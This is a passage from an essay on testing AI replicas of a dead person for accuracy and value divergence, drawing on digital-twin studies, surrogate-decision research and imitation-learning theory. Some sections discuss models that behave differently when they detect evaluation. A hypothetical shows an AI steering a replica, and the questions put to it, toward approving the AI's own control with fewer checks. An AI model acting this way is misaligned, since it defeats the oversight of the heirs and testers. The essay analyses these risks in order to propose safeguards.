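A high correlation can mislead too, depending on how the researcher calculates it. Zhang and Ma tested replicas from six models on the held-out tasks from *Twin-2K-500*. The correlations were medium to large across several questions within one person, but most were below 0.30 across people on a single question, and on about half the tasks these were no better than chance could produce. High within-person correlations are easier to achieve because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. A replica that agrees that honesty is important and disagrees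 that stealing is fine will correlate well with almost anyone.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of replicas that reproduced a group effect fairly well but did not match individuals. In a classic experiment, people choose between a safe and a risky programme, and their choice depends on whether the description mentions lives saved or lives lost. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their replicas' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their replica's was 0.003, so a stranger's replica would have predicted the person's answer about as well.

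Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. Wang and colleagues asked whether replicas could replace the missing people in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. That would require a correlation of about 0.32, but the highest they found was 0.26. Newer models weren't reliably better. In a test on political attitudes, a later version of the Qwen model came closer to the human averages than its predecessor but was slightly worse at telling individuals apart.

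### People far from the average

In Di Cursi and colleagues' personality test, which used the posts of 125 Facebook users, GPT-4 estimated openness to experience well on average but poorly for the least open users. Its average error on a five-point scale was 0.50, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from the general population. But the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open. Most people in the sample were very open, so a model that described everybody that way would do well on average. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts.

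These models were old or small, and the users had written fewer than 900 words each on average, so a current model with forty years of letters should do better. The method of checking is still useful, and a company that reports one average for all its replicas should also report the average for the people whose answers were furthest from the norm.

Peng and colleagues' replicas were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious habits. Richer material can reduce these gaps. When Park and colleagues combined interviews and surveys, the gaps by education and income shrank until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people themselves answered. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, which is a reason to check the replica's answers about the woman's faith closely.

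Replicas may also be poor at answering as of a particular date. Zhang and Ma used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic and found that telling models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events made little difference to their accuracy, although the models usually recognised the information. The judge therefore can't assume that a replica told to answer as the person would have in 1998 will leave out what she came to believe later.

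### How well relatives do

When a patient can no longer decide, doctors already rely on relatives to say what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a review of 16 studies that tested how accurate such judgments are. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their stand-ins tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins, the predictions were right about 68% of the time.

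Stand-ins whom patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median accuracy of 71%, but it includes two small studies from the 1990s in which discussion was associated with higher accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make partners less likely to say that they don't know, so the talks may increase confidence more than knowledge.

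Relatives lose individuality much as replicas do. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their relatives considered treatments for a stroke. On whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug, they agreed 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and relatives predicted "yes" 195 times. With those proportions, pairing patients and relatives at random would produce agreement 95.1% of the time. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room the relatives used:

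(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of them had a relative who predicted it.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule, using only patients' medical prospects, could predict their treatment choices about as accurately as their relatives could. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%.

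Relatives do have information of their own, but their wishes can also influence the decisions they make for someone else. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates try to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. Similarly, a daughter who is frightened of risk may choose more cautiously than her less fearful mother would have.

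Patients are not perfectly consistent either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes unpredictably. That 30% is the share of patients who changed their minds about something, not the share of answers that changed, so dividing the relatives' 68% by the remaining 70% would not give a normalised accuracy. But some of the relatives' errors must come from patients whose wishes were unsettled.

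### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of predicting a patient's choice from surveys of similar people mainly to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who formally proposed it in 2014. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that would fine-tune a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires.

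Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised an objection to this proposal that anticipates the results above. They warned that such a model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite one. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that depends on how strongly the builder fine-tunes the model, and say that only testing will settle it. The evidence so far partly supports both positions. In Park and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on interviews and other people's survey answers raised a smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but the replicas still made unrealistic choices in the money games.

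Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails contain evidence of what she wanted, her doctors and relatives can read them, and if they don't, the model can only offer a plausible guess based on other people. Earp and colleagues' own example fits the first case rather well. They imagine a predictor that cites an email in which a man says he would never want to live in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke, but a search engine could have found that email.

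But in intermediate cases, many small remarks, none of them about medicine, may together make one choice more likely, and a model can combine more of them than a tired relative can. Park and colleagues' interviews contained this kind of indirect evidence for about four in ten survey questions. For the half of the questions on which the interviews contained no evidence, Marchegiani's second criticism applies in full.

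*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working predictor based on machine learning, developed by Starke, Jox and others. They tried several methods on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a study of ageing. The prototype reached up to 70.6% accuracy, about as good as relatives. It predicted survey answers, and no patient's treatment depended on it. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a prototype of their own, more personal design.

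### Is beating a relative enough?

Earp and colleagues first argued that a predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Critics replied that this ignores the expense, effort and loss of privacy involved, and that a predictor used to overrule relatives should clearly outperform them. Earp and colleagues now accept that a large improvement in accuracy would make the strongest case for using a predictor. They add that one no better than a relative could still help patients who have nobody to decide for them, or relieve a family that doesn't want to decide alone.

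A replica that would speak for the woman should have to do more than predict her answers better than her daughter does. A rule that uses no information about individuals can predict as accurately as relatives, so a replica could beat the daughter just by learning what most people want. It should have to beat both the daughter and the rule on the same questions, and do so where the woman's answers differ from the rule's.

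Accuracy is also only one reason doctors ask families. Shalowitz and colleagues list others, including respect for the people closest to the patient, the decision's effect on them, and the patient's own view of who should decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that they, not the prediction, should determine how the decision was made. If the woman chose her daughter because she trusted her, a slightly better score doesn't mean she would trust a replica in the same way.

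The kind of error matters as well. Relatives' mistakes partly reflect their own fears and hopes, which differ from family to family, but replicas built on one model may all be wrong in the same direction. In Zhang and Ma's tests, replicas from five models refused a hypothetical vaccine 0.2% to 9.4% of the time, while about 45% of people typically refuse it. A hospital that relied on such replicas would give the vaccine to most people who didn't want it.

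The daughter and the replica may be more useful together than either is alone. Suppose that each correctly predicts 70% of the patient's yes-or-no decisions and that their errors are independent. They will agree on 58% of decisions and be right in about 84% of those cases. Their accuracy when they agree is probably lower in practice, because both lean towards what most people want and so make some of the same mistakes. When they disagree, the doctor learns that the question is open and can look for other evidence.

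None of this carries over easily to giving orders. A relative at a bedside answers one question, usually with a doctor present who can object. A replica accepted as a principal would decide many things that nobody had tested it on, and replicas have so far done worst on decisions about money. An AI system could reasonably let a replica choose the flowers for a grave on evidence that would be far too weak to let it sell the house.

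### Scoring the answers that set her apart

The judge can test both of the woman's candidates on decisions in the held-out letters, such as whether she took the job, lent the money, had the operation or forgave the friend. Each question should describe only what she knew at the time, without hinting at what followed. The company's language model without her letters should answer the same questions to provide the generic baseline.

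The judge should then score her unusual answers separately. In the invented example of 100 questions, the baseline matched 65 of her answers and the replica matched 70. Suppose the replica matched 62 of the 65 answers the baseline matched, but only 8 of the other 35, where she differed from the expected answer. Its overall score is still 70%, but it matched less than a quarter of her unusual answers.

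The judge needs both figures because, if the questions were yes-or-no, flipping a coin would match about half of the 35 but also get about half of the easy ones wrong. Some of the 35 answers may have been slips or reflected a passing mood, so the fairest questions to use are those to which she gave the same unusual answer more than once. For example, if she turned down a promotion three times when most people would have taken it, a candidate for being her should turn it down too.

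## How a replica can pass its tests and still hold different values

The woman's replica might fool her friends, match most of her held-out answers and turn down the promotion, and still want different things than she does. A value divergence is a difference between what the candidate and the original would choose on matters important to the original. Most decisions people make are small, so a replica could differ from her on nearly all the important ones and still score well.

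### Why people care so much about values

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version of the story, his mind is unchanged. In each of the others, he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, the only version in which people on average disagreed that he was still Jim.

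In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait and left the rest of the mind unchanged. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. A pill that stopped someone "being a jerk" scored 64%, so people count moral improvements as changes too. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later research, reports that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. A replica that is kinder than the woman was may therefore seem like a different person to her family.

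In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, about real patients they were close to. Each patient had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest or less empathetic; Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient was still the same person underneath. The averages were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

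The researchers also estimated the separate effect of each symptom across all three diseases. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. For loss of language the figure was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The memory result is less certain because the survey measured moral change with fifteen questions and memory loss with only one, and a noisier measure makes a real effect harder to detect. The same person also rated both the symptoms and the identity change, so a wife who felt that her husband had become a stranger may have judged his character more harshly.

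A more basic objection, from Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, is that people who say Jim is "not the same person" may mean only that he has changed a lot. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes this criticism. On Starmans and Bloom's view, Jim without a conscience still owes his old debts and can keep his passport. Lithuanian has separate phrases for numerical sameness (being the same individual) and qualitative sameness (having the same characteristics). When researchers used these phrases, participants were more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was still numerically the same person.

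Everett and colleagues tried to answer the criticism by asking about duties. They had 290 people imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. When the swap caused no other change, 18% said that neither patient was their loved one. This rose to 32% if both patients had also lost their memories and 40% if they had lost their consciences. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the gap between 32% and 40% could be due to chance. But when told they could save only one patient, participants were also more likely to save neither if the patients had lost their consciences than if they had lost their memories. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that people had more than resemblance in mind, since we owe special duties to particular people. I find this unconvincing, because the patients without consciences felt nothing when the scientist threatened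 to torture their families, and someone might decline to save such a man while being quite sure that he was her husband.

So these experiments don't show that a change of values makes someone a numerically different person. They also tested the complete loss of a conscience, whereas a replica's values are more likely to be slightly off. The category of moral traits is loose, too. *Putting your money where your self is* points out that Strohminger and Nichols counted conscientiousness as a moral trait, though psychologists usually treat it as part of personality. The experiments do establish that relatives are likely to mind a change in her values more than a gap in her memories, while the friends in the ten-minute chat games judged almost entirely by manner. An AI that takes orders from the replica has a simpler reason to care about a change in values. If the replica cares less about her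 brother than she did, he may lose his home, whereas forgetting a holiday would only make a conversation awkward.

### Rare decisions that a test is unlikely to include

Suppose the replica answers 300 yes-or-no questions and agrees with the woman every time. The judge would have to choose questions on which she never wavered, because otherwise she wouldn't have matched all her own answers either. If the replica's true rate of disagreement is p, its chance of getting through 300 questions without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that is

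0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The judge can therefore be 95% confident only that the replica disagrees with her less than about 1% of the time. Over 10,000 similar decisions, it could still disagree with her about 100 times. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would have required her to answer about 30,000 questions.

The errors may also fall on the decisions that matter most. If one decision in a thousand is momentous, such as whether to disinherit her brother, a random sample of 300 will include none of these about 74% of the time. A replica that got every momentous decision wrong and everything else right would then pass with no errors. Over 10,000 decisions, it would make about ten errors, all of them serious.

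Testing only momentous decisions would leave few cases in the record to compare. If she made eight in her life and the replica matches all eight, its true rate of disagreement on such decisions could still be as high as 31%. Her answers to hypothetical questions about other such decisions, collected while she was alive, would have helped, but what people said about themselves was a poor guide to how they played Park and colleagues' games for real money.

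### Values that the model supplies

Many different women would fit her letters equally well, so the language model has to fill in what the letters leave out. It may use whatever is typical of women like her, but a model's default can differ from most people's. For example, Zhang and Ma's replicas accepted the hypothetical vaccine far more readily than people do.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation for such defaults. To predict text well, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Its developers then train it further to answer as one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this account, the Assistant's traits explain most of what an AI assistant does, and the model builds those traits from characters it learned to imitate in its first training.

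In one example of a model filling a gap, Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, and they think it extremely implausible that training gave Claude any such aim. The model seems to have produced a secret that fit the kind of character it was simulating. Asked what the woman secretly regretted, the replica may similarly produce a regret typical of widows in novels.

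### The Assistant behind the role

To act as a replica, the model has to play the woman instead of the Assistant, and it may not change roles completely. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern complains that chatbots imitate him badly even though they have access to millions of words he has written. He thinks that GPT-3, released in 2020, had a better grasp of him than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro, and he blames the training that fixes the Assistant's personality. This is one writer's impression of imitations of himself, and he has founded a company to build an alternative. But if he is right, a newer model could be much better at reasoning about the woman and still be worse at setting aside the Assistant's personality to play her.

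The Assistant's good manners are a particular problem for value divergence. Suppose the woman held grudges and refused to lend money to anyone who had once let her down. The Assistant is patient and forgiving, so a replica that mixes her character with the Assistant's might complain in her own words about a nephew who had let her down and then lend him the money.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the character affects what the model does. They contrast a model that is like an alien creature behind a mask, pursuing its own aims through the role, with one that is more like an operating system, running the character without wanting anything. In the first case, every replica built on that model would have the same hidden aims behind it, and adding more of her letters wouldn't remove them. The second case avoids that problem, but the model might still run a version of the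 Assistant that has read her letters.

The judge can check for this by having the company build replicas of several very different people on the same model and asking them the same moral questions. If the replicas of a miser and a missionary would both forgive the loan, the fact that the woman's replica would too is weak evidence about her values. The judge can also look inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found internal patterns that were active when a model read about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. Adding one of these patterns to the model's processing made the Assistant show the corresponding trait. A judge could compare how active the sycophancy pattern is when the replica answers and when the model reads the woman's real letters. This would only find traits that somebody had thought to look for, and it wouldn't reveal what she thought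 about inheritance.

Fine-tuning on her letters should weaken the Assistant's influence, but it can introduce new errors. According to the persona selection model, training on an example makes the character more like someone who would have produced it. After researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models also generated statements about wanting to harm people. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, a nineteenth-century figure. If her letters are full of expressions that were already old-fashioned when she was young, the replica might acquire old-fashioned opinions about marriage that she never held.

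The context of the training examples affects what a model learns from them. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model malicious in general. This suggests that builders should label misleading letters. If the person being replicated once lied to a landlord to protect a friend, a note explaining why might keep the replica from lying in other matters. But the builder has to know why she lied, and may not be able to tell from the letter.

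### Tuning the replica to its test

Builders test a replica, change it and test it again. Some of the improvement in its score is real, but some comes from choosing whichever version happened to do well on those questions. Suppose a company makes fifty versions of the replica, each of which would match 70% of the woman's answers in the long run, and gives them all the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will match about 80. In the earlier example, she repeated 80 of her own answers, so the company could advertise a normalised accuracy of 1. On new questions, the same version would probably match only about 70%.

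A replica can satisfy relatives, as well as questionnaires, and still hold different values from the original person. Suppose a company keeps adjusting a replica of a woman until her daughter is satisfied. The replica would turn into the mother her daughter remembers, or the one she would have liked. The daughter may not know that her mother disapproved of her marriage. If the replica disapproved too, the daughter would be upset, and the company would treat the disapproval as an error and remove it, even though her mother really held that opinion.

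A replica might also behave differently because it recognises the test. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained on documents stating that it added a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these annotations when it was told, or could infer from the prompt, that it was being evaluated. Recent models also sometimes state in their output that they may be in a test. Such a statement doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding anything, but the judge can't assume that it would act the same way with the real house for sale. Questions that arrive among real letters and bills make better tests than a formal examination.

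### Changes after the test

Passing a test is evidence about the version that was tested. The company may later move the replica to a newer language model with different defaults and keep the same name and voice. It may also train the replica for a narrow duty, such as refusing requests for money, and the insecure-code experiments show that narrow training can change behaviour far outside the task. Even if the company changes nothing, a replica that stores its conversations will accumulate material that did not come from the woman. Igor Kiriluk's replica accumulated material that did not come from him within weeks.

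The replica's own mistakes can also make it behave less like her. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes this problem for any program that learns to act by copying somebody. One error changes what happens next, so the program ends up in situations the person never faced, where its training is a poorer guide and further errors are more likely. If the replica wrongly sells the house in March, for example, in April it has to make decisions in circumstances she never faced. The paper cites a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell that if a program errs at a rate of ε in the situations its original would have met, its expected errors over T decisions can be as high as T²ε. At a rate of one error in 1,000, that is up to 10 expected errors over 100 decisions, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't make further mistakes more likely.

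Living people change too, and she might no longer hold her old opinions, so it is hard to say which of the replica's changes are errors. The judge can at least measure them by keeping a sealed copy of the replica that passed and asking both versions the same questions about values every few months. If the current version has become much more generous to the company that runs it, the judge has reason to be suspicious even without knowing how she would have changed.

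### A replica built by an AI that gains from its approval

All of these divergences can arise without anyone wanting them. But suppose the AI system that used to manage the woman's affairs builds the replica itself. It reasons that it is supposed to serve her, that she is dead, and that a model made from her correspondence is the best remaining way to ask her. It then asks the replica whether it may keep managing the money, with fewer checks than before.

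In the earlier example, her letters left twenty yes-or-no questions open, so they fit about a million possible women. Suppose five of those questions concern the AI, such as whether it may spend without asking or overrule her daughter. About 33,000 of the women would say yes to all five, and the AI can build a replica of any of them. That replica will agree with every letter, so no test against the letters will distinguish it from a replica of a woman who would have said no.

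This can happen even if the AI isn't plotting. If its training rewarded it for getting proposals approved, it may have learnt to prefer models of people that approve its proposals, and it might sincerely describe the result as its best estimate of her.

A complete record of her behaviour wouldn't close this gap, because the same behaviour can express different values. She paid her nephew's debts four times. Perhaps she thought families should do this, or perhaps she wished each time that she had the courage to refuse. An AI that is supposed to do what she "really" wanted could defend either reading, and the second may leave it with more money to manage.

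#### Defining a person from data

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify an AI's goal precisely by reference to a human being. According to *Superintelligence 21*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book on advanced AI, the AI would pursue whatever values a certain virtual human would report if he had a large amount of computing power and could make virtual copies of himself. The proposal defines this virtual human as the simplest system that matches high-resolution data about a real human.

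The word "simplest" picks out one candidate from those that fit the data. This has the advantage of fixing the rule in advance, so the AI has no say in which human to consult. But the simplest system that fits may not be the right person. The simplest woman who would have written these letters might well have meant everything in them. Also, no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so the AI would have to search for a good approximation, and the result would again depend on how it searched.

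The data can also be manipulated. In an earlier post, *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano considered a far more powerful agent that can influence the circumstances in which the human's behaviour is recorded. Such an agent could control the contents of the record without the human noticing. The woman's assistant had a modest form of this power because it handled her correspondence for years. It could have influenced which questions she saw and how they were worded, and chosen which of her replies to keep.

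Christiano called his 2012 proposal the first precisely specified goal that he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI, and he assumed far better data than a box of letters.

#### Why the 300 questions no longer help

The calculation for 300 questions assumes that they are a random sample of the kind of decisions the replica will later make. If the AI chooses the questions, it can pick 300 that the replica will get right, and a perfect score then puts no limit on the rate of disagreement.

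A replica can pass an honest test and still be misused if the AI consulting it chooses the questions afterwards. Suppose an independent tester correctly finds that the replica would be wrong about only 100 of 10,000 possible decisions. An AI that knows which 100 can consult the replica only on those, so every answer it gets will be wrong. The AI could also repeat a question until it gets the answer it wants, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If the replica would approve a request 20% of the time, asking ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one approval.

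### Safeguards and what each one leaves open

The simplest protection is to have a notary seal the held-out letters until the final test. But each letter gives only one fair test, because once the builder has seen the questions and the replica's mistakes, they can tune the next version to them. And if the AI handled her correspondence, it has already read most of what is worth sealing. The judge would then need evidence that never passed through the AI, such as paper letters kept by a friend or the memories of someone who was present when she changed her will.

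The replica's builder and tester should be separate, and neither should be the AI that will take orders from the replica. The tester should draw questions at random, add extra ones about momentous decisions, and report the results for those separately. After the test, someone other than the AI should decide which questions reach the replica, word them neutrally and record every answer, including those nobody acted on. If the builder and tester use the same language model, the tester may still miss the builder's errors, because the model will tend to rate answers that match its own defaults as sensible. Independent testing also can't detect a difference that left no trace in the evidence.

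Review by the living original is much stronger, since she can settle questions her letters don't cover. Gwern's design centres on this kind of review. He argues that a replica doesn't need a general solution to value drift if it can keep asking its principal, and he expects that it could then act alone more than 99% of the time. The remaining decisions might still include the most important ones.

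Her review can also go wrong. After approving two hundred sensible letters, she may approve the next without reading it. The replica may persuade her with a good reason to sell the house, although she would never have thought of selling. She should therefore write down her own answer to important questions before seeing the replica's. She may also prefer a more generous version of herself and correct the replica in that direction, in which case she should say whether she wants it to match her or improve on her.

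The last safeguard is to have several teams build replicas independently and to act only when all the replicas agree. If three replicas are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent, they will all agree on 73% of decisions, and only about one in 730 of those shared answers will be wrong. Somebody else has to decide the remaining 27%. But the replicas' errors won't be independent. Replicas from five different models accepted the vaccine too readily. On a question that her letters don't touch, three replicas may agree because they have the same defaults, so the rule is least reliable where there is the least evidence. Using different language models and different parts of her archive reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

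### Asking the human when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues turned the idea of deferring on disagreement into a theorem. Their imitator copies a person, called the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theoretical work had assumed that a learner could start over after a mistake, which isn't possible when selling a house, for example.

The imitator starts with a weighted list of possible models of the demonstrator. Whenever the demonstrator makes a choice, the imitator raises the weights of the models that gave that choice a high probability and lowers the others. At each step it keeps only the models with the highest weights. A model stays in this group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses.

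For each possible action, the imitator takes the *lowest* probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose:

probability of asking = 1 − Σ (lowest probability of each action)

For example, one leading model assigns a 90% probability to the woman lending her nephew money, and another assigns 60%. Their probabilities for refusing are 10% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it lends with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks her with the remaining 30%. If one model assigned 100% to lending and the other assigned 100% to refusing, the lower probability would be zero for both actions and the imitator would always ask her.

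Cohen and colleagues prove five things about this procedure:

1. The imitator may go on asking forever, but its questions become rarer.
2. The true model of the demonstrator stays in the leading group throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the starting weight of the true model.
3. As long as the true model stays there, the imitator's own choices converge on the demonstrator's.
4. Under the same condition, the whole course of events stays close to what it would have been with the demonstrator in charge, in the sense that the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero.
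5. If the demonstrator would have been extremely unlikely to bring about some event, the imitator is unlikely to bring it about too, again while the true model stays in the group.

The fifth result applies directly to rare, momentous decisions. It assumes no limit on how bad an event could be and doesn't require anyone to list the disasters beforehand. If the woman would almost never have disinherited her brother, an imitator that follows this procedure is unlikely to do it either.

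To illustrate the procedure, the researchers simulated an assistant who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The imitator's list of about half a million possible assistants included this one. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in twenty runs.

The guarantee is far weaker than this performance. For a choice between two actions, with a starting weight of one in 1,000 for the true model and α set to one in 100,000, the true model stays in the group with probability 99%. The first theorem then limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 5 × 10¹⁹. An imitator that made one decision a second could ask about every decision for 1.5 trillion years without exceeding that limit. Cohen and colleagues call their bounds' dependence on these quantities a weakness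 and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

They also need assumptions that are hard to meet for a real person. One is that the true model is on the list. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic in many settings, since any computer model will differ somewhat from the human, and expresses the hope that a close approximation would do. Another is that the designer chooses α well, which requires estimating the true model's starting weight. The paper gives no general guidance on how to do that. An AI that wanted a particular answer could draw up a list that left the real woman out, so somebody else would have to write the list and set the weights.

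The fourth and fifth results require what the paper calls fairness, which means the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it. This would often be false for the woman. A bank may refuse an instruction from software that it would have accepted from her, and her nephew may tell the replica a story he wouldn't have dared to tell her.

Above all, the demonstrator has to be available to answer questions. While she lives, each answer lowers the weight of models that predicted something else, so the questions become rarer. The learning stops when she dies. If the leading models disagree about lending to the nephew, they will disagree in the same way each time he asks, and new situations will add disagreements that nobody can resolve.

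The designer then has to do something else with the leftover probability. The imitator could scale up the minimums until they add up to 1, but it would then be acting when it should have asked, and the proofs would no longer apply. It could ask the woman's daughter, but her answers are evidence about herself, so an imitator that learnt from them would gradually become a copy of her. Or it could do nothing. That is often the safest course, but if the roof is leaking, it may be a decision the woman would never have made.

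Anyone who wants to use this method should therefore start years before it is needed, have the original person answer the questions, and stop the learning when she dies. After that, disagreement between the leading models can still serve as a warning. The AI could carry out small tasks when all the leading models give the same answer, and refer everything else to a human executor she had named, who would decide in his own name rather than hers.

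## Reaching a verdict when behaviour and structure disagree

Suppose the woman's two candidates have done well on different tests. The replica satisfied most of her friends and matched most of her held-out answers, but nobody claims that it works as her brain did. The emulation has her wiring and reacts to simulated drugs as she reacted to real ones, but it speaks oddly, and her daughter says it isn't her mother.

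A candidate can come out of the two kinds of test in four ways.

| Behavioural tests | Structural tests | A realistic candidate | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | An emulation of a promptly preserved brain, with settings taken from recordings made during her life | It is a faithful copy, or both kinds of test missed the same fault |
| Passes | Fails | The company's replica, or an "emulation" that speaks through a language model trained on her letters | It is a good imitation |
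| Fails | Passes | An emulation with her wiring but a poor voice and body, or with some of its neurons set wrongly | The copy is good and the interface is bad, or the scan missed something important |
| Fails | Fails | A replica built from a year of text messages, or an emulation of a brain that technicians reached too late | The builders had too little of her to work with |

The ideal digital ghost that Steinhart imagined could pass a personalised Turing test, but even it would fail the structural tests if its builders had only records to work from.

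When a candidate fails only the behavioural tests, the judge should first try to improve the test conditions. Technicians can give the emulation a better voice and a few weeks to get used to its body. If the original person's daughter had rejected the emulation but now recognises it as her parent, the fault was in the equipment. No such repair is possible for a candidate that fails only the structural tests, so the judge has to decide whether its internal workings matter to its identity.

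### The case for letting behaviour decide

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, points out that we ordinarily decide that other people have minds without scanning their brains. The only way to be certain that something has a mind is to be that thing, so we judge others by what they say and do. Anyone who applies a stricter rule to a machine that behaves just as people do needs to justify doing so.

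Behavioural tests also need no theory of the brain, whereas structural tests require deciding which details matter, and nobody knows enough to do that with confidence. Some structural mismatches are probably harmless, since lobster circuits with very different settings can produce the same rhythm.

Harnad also argues that structural evidence gets its value from behavioural evidence. He imagines a patient who seems brain-dead except for activity in one small region. A doctor can trust that activity as a sign of consciousness only if earlier patients who showed it woke up and repeated what people had said at the bedside. Similarly, the density of a receptor in the woman's brain matters to the judge only if it affected what she did or felt.

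These are good arguments about whether a candidate has a mind, but weaker ones about whose mind it is. A daughter who recognises her mother at breakfast relies partly on knowing that nobody else is likely to be sitting in that kitchen with her mother's face. Cheap replicas remove that assurance. Banks have long asked customers for more than a familiar manner because human impostors can imitate one.

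### Block's machine

The standard argument against relying on behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a team that lists every one in which one party replies sensibly, as his Aunt Bertha might. A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

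The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. He adds that they could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The machine could then pass an hour's test with her family while still being a list and a search program.

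Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he doesn't require the producer to resemble a human brain. He thinks that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. On his view, a judge who rejects the replica because of its workings needs a reason to think those particular workings are inadequate, not just unfamiliar.

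#### Could anyone build it?

Block estimates that an hour's test might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10¹⁵ meaningful ones. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. According to a summary in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated that, because of physical limits on how densely information can be stored and how fast it can travel, a machine relying on memorised conversations could pass a test of only a few seconds.

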